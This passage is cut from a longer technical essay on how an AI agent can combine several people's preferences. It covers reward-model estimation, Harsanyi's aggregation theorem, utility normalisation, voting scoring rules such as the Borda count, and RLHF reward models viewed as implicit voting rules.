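Another approach is to ask people to pick the best of three options. Suppose there are two nearly identical red buses and a blue one, and people split evenly between any two of them. If people who like one red bus also like the other, blue wins about half the three-way choices and each red bus about a quarter. If people's utilities for the three buses were unrelated, each bus could win a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies populations whose utilities follow a joint normal distribution. It proves that pairwise answers can't reveal these correlations, while best-of-three answers determine both the averages and the correlations, apart from the zero point and unit. Assuming a normal distribution is a strong restriction because the distribution is symmetric, which excludes a population like the one in the table, where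 a few people care a lot and most care a little.

Response times can help even when each person gives one anonymous answer. In the example, the drift-diffusion model implies that the mild majority would take about two and a half times as long to answer as the strong minority. Echenique and colleagues propose a method that gives quick answers more weight, and they prove that it converges on the true average gap if everyone has the same boundary. In simulations, its error kept shrinking as the data grew, while the Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at the wrong value. The gain was small on real data from 98 people, who made nearly 14,000 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the average of the individuals' preferences, their method scored about 0.998 and Bradley–Terry about 0.993. If boundaries differ, the method can treat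 careful people as indifferent because they answer slowly.

### The price of using more information

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers could use such information in direct methods, which train a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. If some pairs of answers come from the same person, a developer can estimate how much utility gaps vary between people and adjust the training accordingly. This adjustment is approximate. It wouldn't help in the example above because the adjustment is zero when the estimated gap is zero, so a gap of zero still fits the 50% win rate.

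The developer can find the average gap exactly by sending every comparison to a panel with one member of each type of user and using only the unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous panel picks x rather than y are the product of the members' individual odds, which equals exp(β × the sum of their gaps). With one strong supporter of x and nine mild supporters of y, unanimous panels would favour x by about 20 to 1. But only about one panel in 1,400 would be unanimous, so each usable verdict would require around 14,000 answers.

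Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, a direct method of the usual form can reliably lead to the best policy only if its training objective discards every comparison on which the types disagree.

They tested the exact method by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3-8B for three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model matched the true average reward in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% under ordinary training. For direct training, the match rate rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But they resampled the simulated answers until all three types agreed, so they didn't end up with less data, as a developer who had to discard real people's answers would.

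Instead, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons. This uses all the data, but the developer has to train and store several models and collect enough answers from each type. The developer must also make sure that a point means the same on every type's scale.

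## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Even if the agent has measured every principal's cardinal utilities accurately, it needs a reason to add them rather than multiply them or consider only the worst-off person. It also needs an exchange rate between one person's units of utility and another's. The argument for adding is strong, but the arguments for any particular exchange rate are much weaker.

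### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that three assumptions lead to a weighted sum. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states them roughly as follows:

- Each principal's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory.
- The ranking that the agent uses on the group's behalf obeys it too.
- If every principal finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the agent. If at least one of them also strictly prefers it, so does the agent. This is the Pareto condition.

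The agent must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with a positive weight on each person.

The proof is easiest to follow with two people, Tom and Nell. We can plot each lottery as a point whose coordinates are Tom's and Nell's expected utilities. If two lotteries share a point, both people are indifferent between them, so the agent must be indifferent too. The agent's expected utility therefore depends only on the point, and we can write it as *f*(*t*, *n*). If we mix two lotteries half and half, Tom's expected utility for the mixture is the average of his expected utilities for the two lotteries. The same is true for Nell and the agent, because all three obey expected utility theory. So the value of *f* at the midpoint of two points is the average of its values at those points, and mixing in other proportions gives the corresponding weighted average.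 Only functions of the form *w*₁*t* + *w*₂*n* + *c* have this property. The weights are positive because the Pareto condition requires *f* to rise when one person gains and the other loses nothing.

Other formulas can lead an agent to prefer an option that everyone involved likes less. For example, hotel X might have a utility of 1 for Tom and 0 for Nell, hotel Y 0 for Tom and 1 for Nell, and hotel Z 0.4 for each. An agent that dislikes inequality might rank Z above both X and Y. If it follows expected utility theory, it must then also rank Z above a coin toss between X and Y. But Tom and Nell would both prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each.

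The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second assumption in 1967. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving Tom his favourite, although the toss seems fairer. An agent could depart from the theory by preferring the toss to either result. But once the coin had landed, the agent would have the same reason to toss again, unless it took into account that the loser had already had a chance.

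A later paper, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023), derives expected utility for the group from a milder condition together with its other axioms. Under this condition, one gamble is better than another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world.

### Why the weights stay open

Harsanyi's theorem shows that some weights exist but not what they should be. With equal weights, X and Y tie in the example, while doubling Tom's weight makes X best. Both sets of weights satisfy all three assumptions. Insisting on equal weights doesn't help, because each person's unit is arbitrary. If we rewrite Nell's utilities on a scale from 0 to 10, an "equal" sum gives her ten times as much influence as before. Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted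 sum.

Harsanyi tried to supply the missing weights with a second theorem, about an impartial observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of the group and chooses by expected utility. The equal chances give each person equal weight. But to choose, the observer must know whether being Tom in hotel X is better than being Nell in hotel Y, so the theorem already assumes a comparison between people. The philosopher John Rawls also disputed the use of expected utility, and held that people in this position would try to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

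Harsanyi thought that people would agree on how to compare different people's utilities once we stripped away their personal traits, because a common basic preference lies underneath. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, call this preference a "Holy Grail" and leave open whether it would end the disagreement. An agent that has to book a hotel today must act without knowing the answer.

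### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Another objection, from Amartya Sen, is that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from choices between gambles and may not measure how well off people are.

In the earlier example, Tom's utility for the decent hotel was 0.7. A stay there might do him 70% as much good as a stay in the best hotel. Or it might do him only 49% as much good, and his utilities are the square roots of his well-being because he dislikes risk. He would choose the same gambles either way. Suppose the second account is true and Nell is just like him. If both stay in the decent hotel, their utilities add up to 1.4 and their well-being adds up to 0.98. If one gets the best hotel and the other gets the bad one, both totals are 1. The agent would therefore put both in the decent hotel, while a utilitarian who cares about well-being would choose the other arrangement.

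Harsanyi replied that Sen was only refusing to call the sum by its name, which he called a "camouflage operation". Greaves gives a better reply. Before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one improvement in a person's life to be twice as large as another, so "well-being" had no exact scale. Choices between gambles provide one. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague idea precise rather than confusing two different quantities. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) considers another defence, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. Weymark, who had earlier put Sen's objection in formal terms, grants that the defence identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think it gives Harsanyi the moral justification he needs.

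The popularity of Sen's view isn't strong evidence for it. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that economists who would have rejected utilitarianism anyway tended to endorse his critique without examining it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

An agent that acts on people's preferences can avoid much of this dispute. Suppose it can book the decent hotel for both Tom and Nell, or toss a coin to decide who gets the best hotel and who gets the bad one. Both would refuse the toss, because it is worth 0.5 to each of them and the decent hotel is worth 0.7. An agent that maximised total well-being would toss the coin anyway. To respect preferences that everyone shares, the agent has to add up the utilities that come from gambles, whether or not they measure well-being. Sen's objection still matters for the weights, because anyone who sets them by how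 much good an option does each person needs a measure of good that choices between gambles may not provide.

### Which formulas need which comparisons

We can also ask, without considering gambles, which formulas make sense when we can compare people in some ways but not others. The test is whether a formula gives the same ranking after any change of scale that leaves the real information unchanged. d'Aspremont and Gevers apply this test to many formulas, including three well-known ones.

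The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's utilities. Leximin ranks options by how well the worst-off person does, then breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on. The Nash product multiplies together each person's gain over a fallback, which is the outcome if the principals can't agree. John Nash introduced it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems.

| What we can compare between people | Changes of scale that must make no difference | Sum | Leximin | Nash product, given a fallback |
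|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each person's zero and unit can change separately | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Sizes of gains and losses | Zeros can change separately, but the unit only for everyone at once | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Levels (who is better off) | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Fails | Survives | Fails |
| Both | The zero and unit can change, but only for everyone at once | Survives | Survives | Survives |

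In the second row, the sum is the only formula left if we add three conditions: the formula treats everyone alike, it ranks an option higher when everyone is better off, and its order of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. (The Nash product fails the last condition because it also uses the fallback.) d'Aspremont and Gevers proved this in 1977 with a short argument from the mathematician John Milnor. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 5 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 4, so both total 6. Since the formula treats people alike, we can sort each pair from lowest to highest, which gives (1, 5) and (2, 4). Since each person's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 1 from both first numbers and 4 from both second numbers, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). Sorted again, both are (0, 1), so the two options must tie. The same steps work for any two options with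 equal totals and any number of people.

Leximin needs no common unit, but it gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, so preventing a tiny loss to that person outweighs a large gain for a thousand others. It also conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions, because it ranks Z above X and Y in the earlier example.

The Nash product is attractive because it needs no comparison between people's utilities, but its ranking depends heavily on the fallback. Suppose option X brings Tom a gain of 10 and Nell a gain of 2, for a product of 20, while option Y brings each of them a gain of 5, for a product of 25. If Tom's utilities are measured in units a tenth of the size, the products become 200 and 250, so Y still wins. But if Tom's fallback were 4 points better in the original units, the products would be 6 × 2 = 12 and 1 × 5 = 5, and X would win. Tom would get the option he prefers because he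 has less to lose. That may be reasonable in a negotiation between firms, but it is harder to defend when an agent divides medicine between patients. The formula also does not rank options that leave somebody worse off than the fallback.

### Normalisation as a substitute for comparison

If the agent can't compare people's utilities directly and has no fallback, it can still set each person's scale by a fixed procedure, such as range normalisation, the rescaling from 0 to 1 mentioned earlier. Adding up the rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism.

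Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule for preferences over lotteries that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They mainly change independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so that collective preferences can depend on how strongly people feel. They argue that some such change is unavoidable, since the strength of a preference can be inferred only from comparisons with other options. Dhillon (1998) derives the same rule using a different condition, that if two separate groups both prefer one lottery to another, the two groups together should too.

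These theorems do not show that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone. Sen pointed out in 1970 that other scales are just as symmetrical. For example, we could give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. Researchers often use a similar convention when they calculate how much welfare a voting rule can lose.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) instead proposes variance normalisation, which divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far the utilities typically lie from their average. Everyone's utilities then have the same variance (the standard deviation squared).

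The two methods can choose different options. Suppose Tom and Nell are choosing between four hotels. Tom cares only about having a pool, which A and B have. Nell loves C and sees little difference between the others.

| | A | B | C | D | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's utility | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Nell's utility | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Total after range normalisation | **1.10** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | |
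| Total after variance normalisation | 2.24 | 2.00 | **2.38** | 0 | |

Range normalisation picks A because each person's utilities span one point and Nell slightly prefers A to the other hotels she doesn't care for. Variance normalisation picks C because Nell's utilities are less spread out, so each of her points counts for more.

The family then considers hotel E, which has bedbugs. Nell thinks it's as bad as B and D, but for Tom it is as far below C as C is below A. Tom's zero point therefore moves down to E, which raises his scores for C and D to 0.5. Range normalisation now gives C a total of 1.5 and A 1.1, so the family switches from A to C because of a hotel nobody wants. Arrow made this objection to relative utilitarianism.

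Variance normalisation has a similar problem with copies. If an exact duplicate of C joins the original four hotels, range normalisation still picks A, since nobody's best or worst has changed. But Nell now loves two hotels out of five, so her standard deviation rises to 0.47 and each of her points counts for less. Variance normalisation now gives A 2.25 and C 2.11, so C loses to A, although it won before the duplicate was added.

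### Fixing the set of options

Both problems arise because the agent rescales people's utilities for each decision. Rescaling can also make its choices cycle, so that it picks A over B, B over C and C over A. When there are only two options, any normalisation of this kind puts the same gap between them for everyone who has a preference, so it amounts to majority voting, which can produce such cycles.

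MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend setting the scales once, over all the decisions the agent might face, and weighting the options by their probability of arising, judged before the agent has any evidence. For range normalisation, d'Aspremont and Gevers similarly suggest that Arrow's objection loses much of its force if each person's scale already includes the worst outcome they could imagine. Bedbugs then can't change Tom's scale, because it already includes something worse.

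A fixed scale also reflects the fact that some decisions matter more to one person than to another. But it's much harder to use. To place four hotels on Tom's scale, the agent must know roughly how they compare with everything else that might ever happen to him. MacAskill and colleagues admit this and answer that they are describing which choices are correct, not offering a procedure for making them, which an agent needs. The agent also needs a list of possible options and their probabilities, and a different list can change the answer.

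### Does equal variance mean equal say?

MacAskill and colleagues argue that variance normalisation gives everyone an "equal say". They develop the case mainly for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, where theories take the place of people. The argument arguably suits people better, since it's odd to worry about being unfair to a theory.

One of their arguments starts from a person who is indifferent between all options and so has no effect on the choice. The further someone's utilities are from indifference, the more say that person has. If we measure this distance in the ordinary geometric way, giving everyone an equal say means giving everyone's utilities the same variance. If we measure it by the largest single deviation, the same argument supports range normalisation. They prefer the geometric measure because it treats all directions alike, but concede that it isn't obviously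 correct.

Their other argument is based on how much each person would gain from a tiny increase in their own weight. The chance that the increase swings a choice between two options is proportional to the person's utility gap between them, and the benefit if it does is the gap itself. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and averaging over pairs of options gives a quantity proportional to the variance of the person's utilities. If we counted only the chance of swinging the choice, we would equalise the average gap instead of the variance. Counting the benefit seems right, since people care more about getting their way when more is at stake. But the argument assumes that we know almost nothing about what the rest of the group wants, which is rarely true of a family.

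Defenders of range normalisation have to accept that it gives people with all-or-nothing views a lot of influence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who gives a 1% chance to a theory that forbids all lying and a 99% chance to a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Range normalisation treats a lie under the first theory as being as bad as those ten billion lives under the second. It would then be wrong for this person to lie to a murderer to save their family, even if they gave the first theory only a tiny chance of being true.

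Variance normalisation has a bias in the other direction. Suppose there are 100 equally likely options. Someone who loves one of them and is indifferent between the rest gets a utility gap of about 10 between that option and the others. Someone who likes half the options equally and dislikes the other half equally gets a gap of only 2. The first person can therefore narrowly outvote five people of the second kind who dislike that option. A defender can answer that the first person has no influence on choices among the other options. This is a good answer if the agent will make many decisions, but not if it will make only one.

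Both defenders must also accept that the agent ignores real differences in how much people have at stake overall. Someone who finds every option mildly disappointing gets as much influence as someone whose life depends on the result. If the goal is to maximise welfare, ignoring these differences is a mistake whenever better evidence is available. It is easier to defend as a rule of fairness, which stops people with extreme preferences from controlling the result, or as a convention for cases where no true comparison exists.

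### When principals hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights can fail when people's probabilities differ.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot maximises a sum with equal weights, it splits the cake, and each gets 20. Both would prefer a plan that gives the whole cake to Alice if it's red and to Bob if it's green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights lead the robot to follow this plan, because the colour doesn't affect how much either of them enjoys the cake.

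The robot can follow the plan if the weights change with the evidence. A year later, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell) gave the general rule. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one principal without being worse for another, as each judges it beforehand. To reach such a plan, the agent must estimate each principal's utility using that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what the agent has since observed. If the cake is red, equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Giving her all of it then scores 9 × 30 = 270, and splitting it scores (9 + 1) × 20 = 200. If each person had been only 60% sure, the weights would have become 6 to 4 and the robot would have split the cake. When everybody assigns the same probabilities, the ratio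 between the weights never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

The changes accumulate, so after two independent observations like the first, the weights could be 81 to 1. Over a long period, someone who predicts badly can lose nearly all influence. The result assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This shift in influence may be acceptable between two companies that negotiate a contract with full knowledge of each other's views. It is harder to accept for a patient who believes false claims about a vaccine, because the patient's interests would count for less each time the evidence went against those claims.

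The agreement between Alice and Bob is also suspect, since they both favour the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of red. Whatever the true chance, the bet gives them an expected total of 30, while splitting the cake gives 40. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. An agent that took this view would use its own estimate of the probabilities, keep the weights fixed and split the cake, even though Alice and Bob had both asked for the bet.

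## Scoring rules: points for positions

An agent that has only rankings, and so no measured utilities to rescale, can use points instead. A scoring rule assigns a fixed number of points to each position in a ranking and adds up the points each option receives across everyone's rankings. Plurality and the Borda count are scoring rules, as is negative voting, which gives a point to every option except the one ranked last.

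Only the relative spacing of the points matters. Merlin (2003) points out in *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* that two lists of points give the same result if one is a positive linear transformation of the other. A person's cardinal utilities can be transformed in the same way. With three options, we can therefore give 1 point for a first place and 0 for a last, and choose only *s*, the points for a second place. The value of *s* is 0 under plurality, 1/2 under Borda and 1 under negative voting.

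In the running example, 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A. Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place *s* points and last place 0. A gets 51 points and B gets 49 + 51*s*, so A wins only if *s* is below 2/51, or about 0.039. This is the same threshold as before, when the unknown was how much the majority valued B on average. A scoring rule replaces that unknown with a constant *s*, and the difficulty is justifying the choice of *s*.

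### Why add up points at all?

The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1975 that four conditions lead to scoring rules:

- Anonymity: only the number of people who hold each ranking matters, not who they are.
- Neutrality: the rule treats all options alike, so if two options trade places in everybody's ranking, they trade places in the result.
- Consistency, also called reinforcement: if two separate groups would both choose x, the merged group chooses x too. If several options tie, the merged group's winners are exactly the options that win in both groups.
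- Continuity: if x is a group's only winner, then enough copies of that group outweigh any other group of fixed size.

A rule that picks winners for groups of every finite size meets all four conditions if and only if it is a scoring rule. Without continuity, the other three conditions also allow rules that use one set of points to break ties left by another. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) gives the example of choosing the plurality winner and breaking ties by Borda score.

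The reason is geometric. Anonymity lets us describe a group by how many people hold each ranking, which takes six numbers when there are three options. Merging two groups adds their numbers. By consistency, if x wins in both groups, it wins in the merged group, so the profiles where x wins form a region without dents, as do those where y or z wins. Such regions can fill the space only if the boundaries between them are flat, so a weighted sum of the six numbers decides the winner. Those weights are the points, and neutrality makes them depend only on an option's position.

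Consistency is attractive to an agent that cares about total utility, because an option with the highest total in each of two groups also has the highest total in both together. But it conflicts with majority rule. Suppose two people rank x over y over z, and three others rank y over x over z, y over z over x, and z over x over y. Then x and y each have two first places, two second places and one last place, so every scoring rule ties them. Yet three of the five prefer x to y, and three prefer x to z, so x is the Condorcet winner. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* shows that five voters are always enough to produce this kind of failure. Anyone who insists on always choosing the Condorcet winner has to reject consistency.

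### Young's case for equal steps

In 1974, Young showed that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, consistency, faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that when the group has only one member, that person's favourite wins. Cancellation requires all the options to tie when people are evenly split on every pair.

With three options, cancellation determines *s*. Suppose one person ranks x over y over z and another ranks z over y over x. The two people disagree about every pair, so cancellation requires all three options to tie. Since x and z get 1 point each and y gets 2*s*, *s* must be 1/2.

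This also shows why cancellation is questionable. If both people find y nearly as good as their favourite, it's clearly the best choice for the pair, but if both find it nearly as bad as their worst option, it's clearly a poor one. Cancellation requires a tie in either case, which assumes that a second choice is worth exactly half as much as a first when the last is worth zero. That is a factual assumption about how much people like their second choices, even though cancellation looks like a principle of fairness between opposing votes.

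In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein replace faithfulness with monotonicity and drop the requirement that each person's preferences be transitive. This extends the case for Borda to people whose pairwise comparisons sometimes contradict each other.

### Maskin's argument from intensity

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin starts instead from Arrow's theorem. He accepts one reason for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which is that it prevents spoilers. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 35% rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio, and 25% rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters had put Rubio last, Kasich would have won.

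But IIA also excludes evidence about strength of preference, which Maskin argues isn't necessary to prevent spoilers. The modified condition lets the collective order of x and y depend on how each person orders them and on how many options that person ranks between them. It still rules out plurality in the Trump example, because Rubio's supporters never rank Rubio between the other two.

The number of options ranked between x and y is evidence about the gap between their utilities. Suppose x, y and z have utilities 10, 6 and 1 in some order, and nothing we know in advance distinguishes the three options. If z lies between x and y, the gap between x and y is 9. If z is below both, the gap is 4, and if z is above both, it is 5. The gap is largest when z is in between, whatever the three levels are, so it is also largest on average.

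Maskin then proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the modified condition together with these others:

- The rule handles every profile of strict rankings, so nobody is indifferent between two options.
- It treats all people alike and all options alike.
- It responds positively when an option rises in someone's ranking.
- If several separate groups would each produce the same strict collective ranking, its top option is also the merged group's top option. This is much weaker than Young's consistency, and nearly every rule that anyone uses satisfies it.
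- It is continuous, so an option that ranks at least as high as another in a series of profiles also does so in the profile they converge on.

The theorem also assumes a continuum of people, so that only the share who hold each ranking matters.

A special case shows where the equal steps come from. Suppose everyone holds one of the three rankings in a majority cycle: x over y over z, y over z over x, or z over x over y. If a third of the people hold each ranking, all three options must tie by symmetry. Two thirds of the people then rank x one step above y, and one third rank y two steps above x. Under the modified condition, nothing else affects the order of x and y, so they tie whenever the shares are two thirds and one third, and x wins if its share is larger. One two-step preference therefore cancels two one-step preferences, as in the Borda count. Maskin observes that this compares people's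 preferences, although none of the axioms mentions such a comparison.

Later results have strengthened the theorem. According to *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024), when there are at least four options, only the Borda count satisfies the modified condition, treats people equally and options equally, and respects unanimous preferences, even if the number of people is finite. For three options, *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs other rules that meet all these conditions and also respond positively, so Maskin needs the condition on merged groups in that case. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends Maskin's theorem to finite groups by adding an axiom that limits how much a small change in preferences can affect the result.

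The weak point is the modified condition itself, which lets a rule count how many options someone ranks between two others as evidence of intensity, but not where in the ranking those two fall. Someone may adore their favourite of ten options and barely distinguish the eighth from the ninth, but the condition forbids a rule to treat the gap between first and second differently from the gap between eighth and ninth. Maskin's defence is that an observer who knows nothing about the distribution of utilities can't tell which gap is larger. That is a good defence of a rule people adopt before they know what they'll use it for, but it is much less persuasive for an agent that knows it is choosing hotels and has some idea of how people feel about them, or one that can see that the options in between are near-duplicates.

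### Calculating the points from a distribution

An agent can calculate the points if each person's utility for each option is an independent draw from one known distribution. A person's ranking shows which draw was largest, which was second largest and so on, but not how large they were. The expected utility of their first choice is therefore the expected value of the largest of *m* draws, that of their second choice is the expected value of the second largest, and so on. These values, called expected order statistics, are the points. Other people's rankings don't change them, because the draws are independent.

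The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so if the agent awards each position its expected order statistic, an option's total points equal its expected total utility. Choosing the option with the highest total is then the best the agent can do on average, because it has already used all the information in the rankings. Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer, in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, proved that the best rule is a scoring rule of this kind, and Boutilier and colleagues found that scoring rules maximise expected welfare when the distribution treats all options alike. Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, traces the idea to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who evaluated voting rules by expected utility in 1795.

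If utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, three draws divide the interval into four parts of equal average length. The expected values, from highest to lowest, are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are equally spaced, so the best rule is the Borda count.

An exponential distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large, gives a different answer. If its mean is 1, the smallest of three draws averages 1/3, the middle one averages 1/2 more than the smallest, and the largest averages 1 more than the middle one. From largest to smallest, the expected values are 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3. Subtracting 1/3 from each leaves 3/2, 1/2 and 0, a ratio of 3:1:0, so *s* is 1/3.

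Here are the totals in the running example under four distributions, with the points rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Distribution of utilities | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential in reverse: most values are high and a few are very low | 1, 2/3, 0 | 51 | 83 | 32.7 |
| Uniform, normal or any other symmetric distribution | 1, 1/2, 0 | 51 | 74.5 | 24.5 |
| Exponential | 1, 1/3, 0 | 51 | 66 | 16.3 |
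| Pareto, with the top fifth of values making up 80% of the total | 1, 0.065, 0 | 51 | 52.3 | 3.2 |

B wins in every row. In the last row's Pareto distribution, the top fifth of values makes up 80% of the total, as in the 80/20 rule for wealth. A would win only if that share exceeded about 88%. So the case for B holds even if we are quite uncertain about the distribution, as long as the same distribution applies to everyone.

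Halpern and colleagues report that some critics fault the Borda count for favouring bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The table supports this criticism if utilities are exponential, because second choices then deserve 1/3 and Borda gives them more. But if most options are fine and a few are dreadful, second choices deserve 2/3, and Borda gives compromises too little.

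With four or more options, a symmetric distribution no longer guarantees equal steps between positions. Pivato calculates the points for seven options and a normal distribution. On a scale from 1 to −1, the top four positions get 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0, while Borda gives them 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The gap between a person's first and second choices is larger than under Borda, and so is the gap between their last two.

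The right points also depend on the agent's aim. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, plurality is the best rule for an agent that cares only about the person who ends up best off. An agent that cares only about the worst-off person should use points close to those of negative voting.

### Large groups

The option with the highest expected welfare could still turn out worse than another. Pivato shows that as the group grows, the chance that the right scoring rule picks the option with the highest actual welfare approaches 1, provided that the best option's average welfare stays clearly above the next best's. If the two are very close, the rule may pick the wrong one, but little welfare is lost. The model allows any profile of rankings, even one in which people's rankings are strongly related. It assumes that each person's list of utilities, sorted from lowest to highest, is drawn from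 the same distribution, independently of other people's lists. People's stakes can also differ by amounts the agent doesn't know, provided that the stakes are independent of each other and of the utilities and have the same average for everyone.

This is because each person's true utility differs from the points by a random error, and in a large group the errors nearly cancel. In the running example with uniform utilities, B's expected lead over A is 11.75, with a standard deviation of only about 2.1, so B is almost certainly better. Even if people's stakes also varied, with a standard deviation equal to their mean, B would be better about 99% of the time. In a group as small as a family, the errors cancel less. If three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A, Borda picks B, but B is better only about 70% of the time.

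A larger group doesn't help if the assumptions are wrong. In the earlier case where the outcome matters three times as much to each of the 51 as to each of the 49, A is better even if B is worth half as much to the 51 as A is. The Borda count would then pick the wrong option in a group of any size with the same proportions. Pivato acknowledges that real voters' preferences aren't independent, but says the results still hold if the correlations are not too strong. Pivato (2014) also gives other conditions under which any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner picks the option with the highest welfare in a large population. Those rules pick A in the running example and Borda picks B, so we can't use a group's size to decide which kind of rule to trust.

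The agent therefore needs evidence about the distribution. Pivato suggests surveying a representative sample to estimate people's utilities, then using the results to set the points for everyone else. If people's second and third choices out of four were worth 90% and 75% as much as their favourite, with the last at zero, the points would be 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0. An agent could run this survey with the standard gamble, which is too slow for everyone but practical for a few dozen people.

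Even the best points system gives everybody's second choice the same score, because a ranking doesn't show whether that choice is closer to their first or their last. Approval voting, in which people mark each option as acceptable or not, can capture this difference. Pivato recounts a 1978 result by Robert Weber, who found that approval voting slightly outperforms Borda when there are three options and utilities are uniformly distributed.

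### When the points are utilities

The points for uniform and exponential utilities both rank B above A and A above C, but they can lead the agent to different choices. Suppose the agent can have A for certain or try a plan that yields B with probability 0.6 and C otherwise. With the points for uniform utilities, the plan is worth 0.6 × 74.5 + 0.4 × 24.5 = 54.5, which is more than A's 51, so the agent should try the plan. With the points for exponential utilities, the plan is worth 46.1, so the agent should take A.

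As with the plurality and Copeland scores earlier, an argument for the ranking alone can't settle this choice. Young's and Maskin's theorems are such arguments, and Maskin doubts that attitudes to risk are morally relevant when the options themselves involve no uncertainty. If the agent uses the Borda count only because of those theorems, it can use the points to choose an option but shouldn't use them to weigh risks.

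If the points are expected order statistics from a distribution of utilities, the totals are estimates of welfare and the agent can use them in expected-utility calculations. This requires the distribution to describe utilities measured by choices between gambles and to put everyone on a common scale. When the agent applies the same distribution to everyone, it makes an interpersonal comparison that the rankings don't contain.

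The agent must also recalculate the points when the number of options changes. Under a uniform distribution, a first place is worth 3/4 among three options and 4/5 among four, because the best of four draws tends to be higher than the best of three. Rescaling the points to run from 0 to 1 is harmless within one decision, but it removes this difference, which the agent needs when comparing decisions.

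Finally, the points can replace utilities in a sum but not in every other formula. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) mentions rules that convert rankings into utilities with fixed points, such as Borda's, and then maximise the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose two people both rank an option second out of three, and their utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each has an expected utility of 0.5, but the expected utility of the worse-off of the two is only about 0.37. An agent that used the lower of their two scores, 0.5, would therefore overestimate how well the worse-off person will do.

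## Reward models as hidden voting rules

When developers of language models fit a reward model to the answers of people who disagree, they apply something close to the Borda count, though they rarely set out to choose a voting rule. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues call RLHF the most notable method of alignment from human feedback. Its reward model is probably the most widely used way to turn many people's preferences into one set of numbers.

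### How RLHF works

Developers start with a language model that they have already trained on text and on examples of good answers. This is the reference policy, where a policy is a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. They sample pairs of responses to the same prompt, and annotators pick the one they prefer from each pair. The reward model is often a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, and the developers adjust it until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to its scores, makes the annotators' answers as probable as possible. Finally, they train the language model to maximise

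average reward − λ × (KL divergence from the reference policy)

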